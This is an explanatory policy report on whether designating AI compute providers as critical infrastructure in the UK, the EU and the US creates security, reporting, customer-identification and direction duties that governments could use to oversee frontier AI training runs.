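# Designating AI compute providers as critical infrastructure: the duties that follow and their use for controlling frontier training runs

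## What is a compute provider, and what does it mean to designate one as critical infrastructure?

A compute provider is a company that supplies computing capacity to others, either as a cloud service or by renting out the specialised chips that AI models run on. Most developers of leading AI models depend on such companies. Hospitals, banks and government departments do too, and mainly for that reason several governments have begun to treat data centres and cloud services as critical infrastructure, like power stations and waterworks. This can bring security duties, a duty to report incidents, and state supervision, all meant to keep services running. Some researchers have separately proposed that governments use compute providers to oversee what people do with the computers, specifically the training of the most capable AI models.

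### The layers of the business

Data centres are warehouse-like buildings that house computers and the equipment to power and cool them. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament, sorts them into four types. An enterprise data centre belongs to one organisation, which runs it for its own use. The operator of a colocation data centre rents space to customers. Hyperscale data centres are the very large sites of cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and AI data centres specialise in the heavy computing of AI development. The types overlap, since a hyperscale site may be full of AI chips. It is more useful for a lawmaker to know what each company does than which type of data centre is involved.

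Training an AI model in a data center can involve up to four companies. The colocation operator supplies space, power and cooling. Another company owns the chips. A cloud company, often the chip owner itself, sells access to the chips over a network. It usually does so as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. The customer is the AI developer, which writes the training code, provides the data and keeps the model.

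Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips from a cloud company, which keeps them in a hall leased from a colocation operator. According to the House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (2025), an earlier edition of the parliamentary briefing, the operator of such a building is responsible for physical security and the power supply, while the tenant is responsible for protecting its own equipment, including against cyberattacks. The operator knows the cloud company but may never have heard of the developer. The cloud company knows more about the developer's activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloud companies have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Without access to a customer's code and data, however, they cannot check details such as what kind of data a model is learning from. A legal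 duty therefore yields quite different information depending on which company bears it.

Some companies fill all the roles themselves. Heim and colleagues also count a company that runs a data centre only for its own purposes, called an own-use data centre, as a compute provider, so that a developer could not escape oversight by describing its computing as internal. The narrower commercial sense, a company that supplies others, fits infrastructure law better because a company that serves only itself has no customers to identify and no outside users who lose a service when the machines stop.

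Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own large numbers of chips. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, has become a compute provider as well as an own-use operator, because it now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

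### Where a frontier training run takes place

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its performance. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to compress the information in large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it then learns skills such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant.

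The usual measure of a run's size is training operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. One chip would need many lifetimes to complete a frontier run, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands of chips or more, which run together for weeks or months. Lawmakers who want a rule to apply only to the largest models can set a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. The number of operations gives only a rough idea of what a model can do.

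Because the chips work together, developers have mostly trained frontier models in very large facilities. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training large systems required chips in the same place. The industry and several laws measure such facilities by electrical power. Whether a site is large enough to regulate often depends on its critical IT load, the power in megawatts available to its computing equipment. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to company figures compiled by Epoch AI. By comparison, the United Kingdom's entire data-centre capacity is about 2 gigawatts, according to Clark and colleagues.

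A fleet of that size does much more than train new models. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development and inference, which is the running of finished models for users. In 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government can use a data centre's critical IT load to work out how large a training run the site could support, but not whether anyone is training a model there.

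### The test for critical infrastructure

Definitions of critical infrastructure differ in wording but use the same test, which is the harm that failure would cause. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical security, gives the official British definition on its *Contact Us* page. It covers assets, systems, networks and the workers who run them, where their "loss or compromise" could do major damage to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Fraunhofer's *Critical Infrastructure*, a collection of definitions, reproduces a similar one from the United Nations' telecommunications standards body, covering systems and services whose loss would gravely damage a country's public health and safety, trade or national security. American law also defines critical infrastructure by the harm its loss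 would cause.

An ordinary data centre can easily meet this test. *Data centres*, a UK government factsheet on planned legislation, describes how two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed during a heatwave in July 2022. The failure took down most clinical computer systems at three hospitals, and the trust incurred £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs.

A site that only trains AI models is a weaker candidate. If its power fails for a week, the developer loses time and money, but hospitals and banks carry on. Two parts of the British definition could still cover it. The first is the word "compromise", since the theft of a model's weights might damage national security even if no service stopped. The second is a category that the NPSA mentions alongside essential services: sites that need protection because they could endanger the public, such as nuclear and chemical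 plants. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous could argue that a large training cluster belongs in this category. The comparison is limited because classing a nuclear plant as critical infrastructure helps protect it from attackers, while separate licensing law controls what the operator may do inside.

### A label or a statutory status

Designation is the legal or administrative act that places a sector, a company or a single system under a critical-infrastructure regime. Some designations only declare that a sector is important, and the government then offers help and coordination. Others carry duties set by statute, with a regulator to supervise companies and penalties for those that don't comply. News reports tend to use the same phrase for both kinds.

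The United Kingdom designated data infrastructure as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, but the designation "does not, in itself, introduce any new requirements", according to the House of Commons Library. It covered physical data centres and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In the ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), the government spoke of better visibility of the industry and closer partnership with it, and announced no new legal duty. Companies gained a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and help in coordinating the emergency services, according to the press release, the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. Critical sites are also exempt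 from planned emergency power cuts. Cloud services already had some security duties under 2018 regulations, and the designation did not add to them. In March 2026 the UK government acknowledged that data centres still faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience. The bill that would create them was still before Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

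Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2026. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences, and the regulator can fine a firm up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its Singapore turnover (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*).

A label without legal duties is still useful to a government. Officials learn who runs the large sites and whom to call in a crisis, and legislation may follow, as British commentators expected in 2024. But a company that declines to share information under such a label breaks no law, so using designation to oversee AI training depends on enforceable duties.

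### Four kinds of duty

Four kinds of duty bear on whether a government could see, secure or stop a training run.

The most common requirement is that the operator protect its buildings and systems against attack, theft and breakdown. The law usually leaves the details open. The British regulations of 2018, for instance, require "appropriate and proportionate" action. These security measures can benefit AI developers directly, since the locks and network defences that protect a hospital's records also protect a model's weights from theft.

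A designated provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. Each regime defines a reportable incident in its own way, usually by the effect on the service or on the security of its systems. The British proposals would also include near misses.

Customer identification means establishing and verifying who a customer is, and often who owns it and what it wants the service for. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require this, and states use them in banking to combat money laundering. They are nearly indispensable to a government that wants to know who is training a frontier model, but a regulator concerned with outages has little need for them, because a power failure hurts every customer in the building regardless of who they are.

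The fourth kind of duty is to obey government orders. A power of direction lets a government order a regulated company to do something or to stop doing it. According to the law firm BCLP, the pending British bill would let a minister issue national security directions. How far a minister could use such a power to intervene in a training run depends on the grounds the law allows for using it.

### Protecting a service and controlling its use

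Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers take on four roles in AI regulation. They would secure AI systems against theft and attack, keep records of who uses how much computing, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by restricting customers' access. Infrastructure law already covers security, but the other three roles concern customers' conduct, which a law on resilience may not cover. If a developer trains a dangerous model on a well-guarded cluster and the run finishes on schedule, the provider has delivered the reliable service that the infrastructure regulator wanted and has no outage to report.

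Rules on use also need definitions that resilience rules don't. A power failure affects every customer, so a rule about outages doesn't have to distinguish between chips that are training a model and chips that are serving one. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing that AI companies use to make their models more capable, so they have to define which work counts. They look for a definition that still holds when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and they would rather include some harmless work than miss relevant work.

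The aims of keeping compute services running and controlling training runs can conflict. When a government orders a provider to cut off a customer's training run, that customer suffers the kind of interruption that resilience rules exist to prevent.

However, there is precedent for one body of law that both protects infrastructure and controls who may use it. Heim and colleagues cite aviation, where airlines must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in response to specified violations. Aviation rules do both because lawmakers expressly included duties concerning passengers, and because a dangerous passenger threatens the flight itself. A customer who trains a dangerous model, by contrast, may pose no threat to the data centre.

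Rules that protect a service from disruption may also govern what customers use it for, depending largely on the text of each regime. It matters which companies the regime covers, whether they must identify their customers, and whether a minister may give orders about a danger that comes from a customer's work but does not harm the service.

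## What does European Union law require of cloud and data-centre providers?

NIS2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), is the European Union's general cybersecurity law. It covers companies in 18 sectors, from electricity to postal services, including cloud and data-centre providers. It replaced a 2016 directive that let each member state decide which operators counted as essential, with very uneven results. Like its predecessor, it binds member states, and its duties apply to companies only once they are in national law. Two other EU laws of the same date also affect compute providers. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) covers physical resilience, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a regulation for the financial sector.

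### Which companies NIS2 covers

A company falls under NIS2 automatically, without an official designating it, if it belongs to a listed type, is large enough and offers its services in the EU. The directive's list of "sectors of high criticality" includes digital infrastructure, which covers both cloud computing service providers and data centre service providers.

The size test comes from the EU's standard definition of small and medium-sized businesses. A company meets it by having 50 or more staff, or by having an annual turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. A firm renting out AI chips could exceed both financial thresholds with a few dozen employees. A member state can also include a smaller company for special reasons, for instance if the company is the country's only provider of an essential service or if its failure could endanger public safety.

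A cloud or data-centre provider is an "essential entity" if it is larger than a medium-sized business, meaning it has 250 or more staff, or both turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Medium-sized providers are "important entities". Both classes must take the same security measures and file the same incident reports, but authorities supervise essential entities more closely and can fine them more heavily.

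The directive defines a cloud computing service as one that gives customers on-demand administration of, and remote access to, a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". The listed models include infrastructure as a service, and both private and public clouds count. A company that rents out AI chips by the hour easily fits this definition. A contract that gives one developer an entire cluster for several years fits less well, because the capacity isn't elastic and nobody shares the machines. The provider would probably still fall into the second category, data centre services, which consist of housing, connecting and running computer equipment and providing its power and cooling. The European Parliament and Council added that category because many data centres don't sell cloud services, and it also covers colocation operators.

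According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a directive's articles, the term "data centre service" should not apply to in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. The definition in Article 6 contains no such exclusion, and recitals guide courts in reading the articles but create no rules of their own. In-house data centres are probably excluded anyway, since a company that computes only for itself does not provide a service to anyone.

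The exclusion means only that owning a data centre does not by itself bring a company under NIS2. If the company is in scope for another reason, its duties still cover the data centre. Those duties extend to the systems that companies use "for their operations or for the provision of their services", so a cloud company that trains its own models in its own data centres has to secure those data centres too. A corporate group could complicate this by placing the data centres in a separate subsidiary, because NIS2 applies to each legal entity. An AI developer might also come into scope as a research organisation, a type listed among the "other critical sectors". The definition requires that the organisation's primary goal be applied research for commercial use, and a developer with a large business selling access to finished models could argue that it doesn't meet this test.

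Companies in scope must register with the national authority, giving their name, addresses, contact details, IP address ranges and the member states they serve. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses this information to keep an EU-wide register of cloud and data-centre providers. Governments therefore learn which companies provide computing, but not how many chips they have, how much power their sites can supply or who their customers are. The directive requires identity checks only on customers who register internet domain names.

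### Security measures and the duties of managers

Article 21 of NIS2 requires providers to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their systems. Proportionality depends on the provider's size and exposure to risk, the cost of the measures, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their effects on society and the economy. The measures must follow an "all-hazards approach", so a provider has to guard against burglary, flooding and power cuts as well as hackers.

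The article requires at least ten kinds of measure. A provider must analyse its risks, have procedures for handling incidents, and maintain backups and a recovery plan. It must address security when buying, developing and maintaining systems, and check whether its precautions work. Staff need training and must follow basic practices such as updating software promptly. The list also covers encryption, access controls, multi-factor authentication and supply-chain security.

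The supply-chain security duty covers only the companies that sell a provider its equipment, software and services. A cloud company therefore has to consider the cybersecurity practices of the firm that supplies its servers, but has no corresponding duty to look into the developer that rents them.

Member states fill in the details of the NIS2 rules for most sectors, but the Commission had to do so for cloud and data-centre companies. It did this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which entered into force on 7 November 2024, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*. The regulation's technical annex draws on international standards that many large providers already follow.

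Some of the precautions the European Commission describes would help protect an AI developer's work. Providers should monitor their networks for unusual inbound or outbound traffic that could reveal an attack, and copying out a large model's weights would produce a lot of outbound traffic. They should consider background checks on employees according to their duties, which matters because an insider with administrator access can get past many technical defences. Other precautions, such as fire compartments, emergency power and redundant air conditioning, are meant to keep the machines running. The annex often requires a measure only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", and a provider that omits such a measure must record its reasons.

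Under Article 20, the company's management body must approve the security measures and oversee how the company carries them out. Member states must make it possible to hold managers liable when the company breaches Article 21. Managers must also take training so that they can judge cybersecurity risks themselves.

### Reporting incidents

NIS2 requires providers to report significant incidents to the national computer security incident response team, a public body that helps companies deal with attacks, or in some countries to the supervisory authority. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services a system offers.

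When a cloud company establishes that intruders have reached its storage systems, it must report the incident in stages. Within 24 hours, it must send an early warning that indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of establishing the intrusion, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact and any technical traces of the attack. A final report is due within a month of that notification and must describe the incident in detail, including its likely root cause and the countermeasures taken. If the incident is still going on by then, the company must send a progress report, followed by the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

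The time limit for reporting a significant incident starts when the provider becomes aware of it. The European Commission treats a provider as aware once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that such an incident has occurred. The provider must make that assessment promptly, even if the information came from a customer or a journalist. Providers may also report near misses, which are events that could have compromised a system but did not, but they are not required to.

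In the directive itself an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. The implementing regulation replaces this general wording with specific tests, and its list is exhaustive. The main ones for compute providers are these:

| Effect of the incident | Cloud provider | Data-centre provider |
|---|---|---|
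| Complete loss of a service | More than 30 minutes | Any duration |
| Limited availability | More than one hour, for more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller | More than one hour |
| Data compromised, malicious act suspected | Any number of users | Any number of users |
| Data compromised by other causes | More than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller | No separate test |
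| Compromised physical access to a data centre | No separate test | Always significant |
| Direct financial loss to the provider | More than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | The same |

Availability is limited when a service runs considerably slower than usual or some of its functions are missing. For a cloud service with 2 million EU users, the 5% test is met when more than 100,000 of them are affected for over an hour. For services with more than 20 million EU users, the threshold is 1 million users. User counts include people and organisations associated with business customers, so a bank's clients may count as well as the bank.

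These tests fit a general cloud service better than a training cluster. A developer in California that rents chips in Sweden is not a user in the EU, so a slowdown that affects only that developer would not count towards the 5%. Other tests could still apply, since a complete loss of the service is reportable after 30 minutes and financial losses are reportable above €500,000. A provider that charges €2 an hour for each of 50,000 chips and loses all that income would pass that amount in just over five hours. The financial test counts lost revenue and compensation to customers, but not fines or ordinary upkeep costs.

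The European Commission also set several tests for a significant incident that apply to every kind of provider in the regulation. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause a death or considerable damage to someone's health. A suspected malicious intrusion is significant if it could severely disrupt operations, even if the intruder has so far only gained access in preparation for a later attack. Repeated small failures count as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, share an apparent root cause and together pass the financial threshold. Scheduled maintenance does not count as a significant incident.

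Another test covers the theft of trade secrets, but only the provider's own. A developer that rents a cluster is a customer, so the theft of its model weights would have to qualify under the test for data compromised by a suspected malicious act. That test refers to data "related to the provision of" the service, which most naturally includes data that customers store there.

### Supervision, fines and the responsible state

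Under NIS2, authorities may check on an essential entity at any time. They can inspect its sites, make random checks, order regular security audits, scan its systems for weaknesses, and demand the data and documents they need for supervision. They can check on an important entity only when they have evidence or an indication that it is breaking the rules. In both cases, an authority that asks for information must state its purpose and specify what it wants. It cannot use these powers to collect material unrelated to cybersecurity, so it would have difficulty justifying a request for a list of customers training large AI models.

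If an authority finds a breach, it can issue warnings and binding instructions, order the company to stop the conduct, require it to tell customers about a serious threat, or make the breach public. In an essential entity, it can also install a monitoring officer for a set period. NIS2 provides two last resorts against essential entities that miss a deadline to fix the problem. Authorities can suspend, or have another body suspend, a certification or authorisation for some or all of the company's services, and they can ask the competent body or court to temporarily bar the chief executive from managing the company. The suspension power has limited use against cloud companies because NIS2 requires them to register but not to obtain a licence, so it works only where another rule requires a certificate or permit.

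These powers to direct providers depend on a breach of the directive or on an incident. An authority could probably order a provider to isolate a customer whose software was attacking the provider's network, since binding instructions may include measures to prevent an incident. If the provider's systems were secure and working, the authority could not order it to end a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous. The directive leaves member states responsible for their own national security, so a government might have that power under separate national law.

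National law must set the maximum fine for breaching the security or reporting duties. For essential entities, this maximum must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, it must be at least €7 million or 1.4%, again whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum for any group with turnover above €500 million, which includes all the largest cloud companies. Member states may set higher maximums and add periodic penalties that accumulate until a company complies.

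Under NIS2, companies in most sectors answer to the state where they are established, but cloud and data-centre providers answer to a single state for the whole of the EU, the one where they have their main establishment. This is the state where the company predominantly takes its decisions on cybersecurity. If it takes those decisions outside the EU, the main establishment is where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the most employees in the EU. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the states where it offers services, and comes under that state's jurisdiction. If it doesn't appoint one, any state where it provides services may take legal action against it.

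This test does not consider where the chips are, so another country's authority may supervise the operator of a very large AI data centre. The host government can then take supervisory measures only if that authority asks for help, and only within the limits of the request, though it may also ask that authority to act. The arrangement spares companies from answering to 27 supervisors, but it makes the quality of oversight across Europe depend on the few countries where large providers have their headquarters.

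### Critical entities and suppliers to banks

The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive is closer to designation in the ordinary sense, because member states examine individual operators and identify those whose services are critical. It covers digital infrastructure, but the European Parliament and Council exempted that sector from the chapters on operators' resilience, entities of particular European significance and supervision, because NIS2 already requires physical protection of computer systems. A data-centre company that a state identifies as critical therefore does not face a second set of security rules. The main effect is that it becomes an essential entity under NIS2 whatever its size, so a state can use the CER Directive to place a small but important provider under NIS2's stricter supervision.

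DORA makes banks, insurers and other financial companies manage their dependence on technology suppliers, and it replaces NIS2's security and reporting rules for those companies. It also lets the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate individual suppliers as critical. The authorities consider how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

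The authorities published the first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as IBM, SAP and the data-centre operators Equinix and Digital Realty. Several of these companies also supply computing to frontier developers, but they are on the list because banks depend on them. The specialist AI cloud firm CoreWeave is not on the list.

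One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. It can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations, for example on security or the use of subcontractors. A supplier that obstructs the overseer faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A supplier may refuse to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but the overseer may then make the refusal public. As a last resort, national financial supervisors can require banks to suspend their use of the service until the supplier deals with the risk, or to end their contracts.

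That sanction is powerful against a company with many banking customers. But it applies only to the services that financial firms use, so an overseer could not use it to suspend an AI developer's contract with the same cloud company. Authorities under the two systems do exchange information. Under NIS2, an authority that takes enforcement action against a designated supplier must inform the forum where financial supervisors coordinate their oversight.

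### National laws and pending proposals

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for financial penalties, as reported in The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

The Dutch cybersecurity law has applied since 15 August 2026 (Gemeente.nu, *Cyberbeveiligingswet van kracht*, 2026). It came into force together with the Dutch law on critical entities, and the two add security requirements for about 8,000 organisations (Telecompaper, *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*). In France, the National Assembly passed its bill on 17 November 2026, but deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text (LCP, *Cybersécurité*, 2026). French organisations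 will then have time to adjust, with full compliance planned for the end of 2028 (Musset, *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*, 2026).

Ireland's delay matters more for compute providers than the country's size suggests, because several large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. If a company's main establishment is in Ireland, other member states can't simply step in while Irish law is missing. Ireland was still in breach in August 2026 and faced a penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026).

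Transposition of the CER Directive has also been incomplete. In April 2026 the Commission took Bulgaria, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to the EU Court of Justice for failing to transpose it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU*.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed targeted amendments to NIS2 as part of a wider cybersecurity package, partly to make the law clearer, according to a local news report, Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. The package also included a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 regulation on ENISA and the certification of technology products. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a single reporting point, run by ENISA, so that a company hit by an attack could file one report instead of several under NIS2, DORA and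 data-protection law. This would make reporting cheaper for companies but would not widen the definition of a reportable incident.

None of the laws described so far regulates how much AI training capacity a provider has or sells. NIS2 mentions artificial intelligence as a tool for detecting and preventing cyberattacks. The AI Act does set a compute threshold, but the resulting duties fall on model developers.

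The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 3 June 2026, is intended to expand computing capacity for AI. Its initiatives aim to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists among the proposal's aims support for both the development of AI, which includes training, and its deployment. *Proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), by Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC, emphasises deployment. It states that the EU's existing programme of "AI factories" and "gigafactories" provides high-capacity computing for businesses and researchers, and that the new act would add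 cloud and data-centre capacity so that AI can spread more widely.

The proposal follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council decide as equals, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The proposal also contains criteria to help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control. These criteria concern who controls the provider, which matters because of Europe's dependence on American companies, and a provider could meet them without knowing what any of its customers was training.

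## What would designation change in the United States?

In the European Union, cloud and data-centre providers above a certain size have security and reporting duties by law. In the United States, belonging to a critical infrastructure sector mainly makes a company eligible for government help, and binding rules come from other laws or from contracts. In June 2026, the American Security Project, a think tank, recommended a new sector for AI data centres in *Securing the Stack*. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended a broader sector for AI as a whole in *The Invisible Backbone*.

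### Sixteen sectors and their lead agencies

A 2001 statute, 42 U.S.C. 5195c, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition lists no industries and imposes no duties on companies. An April 2024 presidential memorandum, National Security Memorandum 22, divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency, or sometimes two. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads half of them.

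| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| CISA | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of War (Defense) | Defence industrial base |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |
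| Agriculture; Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Homeland Security; Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Homeland Security; General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |

The lead agency studies the sector's risks, keeps in contact with its companies and coordinates federal help in an emergency. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists what companies can get, often free: help responding to incidents and staying in operation, cybersecurity software, tailored threat intelligence, and access to federal systems such as Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, which monitors networks for weaknesses. Designation also influences which industries agencies prioritize when they are short of staff and money.

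Designation does not by itself require companies in a sector to get a licence, register or meet a general security standard. Where strict rules exist, Congress has made them separately. For example, chemicals remained one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors after the federal programme that set security standards for high-risk chemical plants expired in 2023, but the plants no longer had to meet those standards. Congress had still not renewed the programme in February 2026.

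Lead agencies can set minimum security requirements only where a statute authorizes them to, because a presidential memorandum can tell agencies how to use their powers over private companies but can't create new ones. The American Security Project's claim that lead agencies have this authority is therefore true only where such a statute exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to accept this limit, since it asks Congress to empower the executive to set security baselines for AI infrastructure, as well as asking the president for a designation.

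### Where cloud companies already stand

Cloud companies belong to the information technology sector, along with other suppliers of hardware, software and computing services, so CISA is already their lead agency. A new AI sector would move some of their business out of the information technology sector or place it in both.

According to the American Security Project, a think tank, AI data centres have no critical infrastructure sector of their own, so they fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. It concludes that no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack. It adds that no federal rule requires background checks on people who work in them.

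As a customer, the federal government imposes security requirements on cloud companies. Cloud services that host federal systems must meet the standards of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which include physical protections against insiders. A provider doesn't have to apply these standards to a separate cluster that it rents to an AI developer, though it may choose for commercial reasons to run all its sites to the same standard.

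### CISA's four tests

The defence authorisation act for 2021 required the Department of Homeland Security to review the list of critical infrastructure sectors. CISA then proposed four tests for whether an industry should become a sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation uses these tests to argue for designation, but their result is less certain for compute providers than for AI as a whole.

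A sector must consist of assets, systems or networks that provide common functions. Compute providers meet this test because they all supply computing capacity. But AI compute is difficult to separate from the rest of the cloud business, because one site can hold both a hospital's records and a developer's training cluster. Americans for Responsible Innovation's definition covers facilities whose "primary purpose" is developing, training, deploying or operating AI. Under that definition, a building full of AI chips would be in the sector, but a mixed site with more AI chips might not be.

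Disruption of the sector must also have debilitating effects. The American Security Project counts more than 440 public-sector uses of AI in which the system's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. These uses depend on inference and would be disrupted immediately if the data centres behind them failed. AI compute as a whole could therefore meet this test because of inference, but a site used only for training would still be a weak candidate, as it is under the British definition.

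For an industry to become its own sector, existing regulation and governance must be inadequate for its risks. This test is the hardest for compute providers to meet, judging by what happened to space systems and the bioeconomy, which CISA proposed for evaluation under the same framework. The 2024 memorandum made neither a sector. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. The American Security Project complains that data centres are also spread across several sectors, but this is the same situation that counted against space.

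Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that no existing authority governs AI's risks at the scale its use requires, and that AI has unique weaknesses. It names poisoned training data, stolen model weights, "distillation" (training an imitation model on the original's answers), and the reliance of many products on a few underlying models. These are good reasons to treat AI developers differently from other software companies, but weaker reasons to create a new sector covering compute providers, because three of the four concern how models are built and used. Only weight theft depends heavily on data-centre security, and ordinary security measures help against it.

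The remaining test is whether the sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings. Large cloud companies would gain little because they already have a lead agency. AI developers, chip designers and specialist data-centre operators would probably gain more, because they are less sure which part of the government to talk to.

### What Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes

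In the report, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov divide their AI sector into four parts: developers with their models and weights, data centres and other computing infrastructure, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver finished models to users. Power and communications infrastructure built specifically for AI computing, such as a generating plant on a data-centre campus, would also count. The sector would thus cover compute providers, data centres that companies run for their own use, and developers, making it wider than anything in European infrastructure law.

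Much of their argument concerns AI's dependence on other infrastructure. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and the large transformers that serve them can take months or years to replace. The chips in a training cluster must exchange data constantly, and according to the report, losing as little as 0.1% of the packets can stall a run. Traffic from data centres in different places passes through a small number of exchange points, so an attacker could cut off many data centres without touching the buildings.

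Under the proposal, the president would issue a memorandum that assigns AI a lead agency and adds AI to the national risk plan sent to the president every two years. The agency would identify "systemically important entities", the companies that should have priority for government resources and security standards. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they lawfully could with companies. The lead agency could also coordinate the use of existing laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence. The proposal mentions that act as a way to secure supply chains and speed up construction, not as a way to halt training runs.

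Another recommendation comes closer to oversight of frontier models. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would classify AI systems by how advanced they are, what they are for, where they are deployed and how much harm they could do, and the government would use the results to decide which companies belong to the sector. Officials would need detailed information from developers to classify systems well, but designation alone would give them no power to demand it.

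The group also wants Congress to direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards. This would matter more for the security of frontier training than the designation would. It would require legislation, which Congress could pass without creating a sector.

The recommendations would not require providers to identify their customers, although the report cites a case where this mattered, in which a state-linked university in Shenzhen gained access to advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The Commerce Department's separate proposal on customer identification addresses that problem.

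### The attacks of 2026

Supporters of designation point to wartime attacks on data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian Revolutionary Guard drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media linked the strikes to suspicions that the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. CyberScoop mentions Ukrainian drone strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries, which disrupted internet services.

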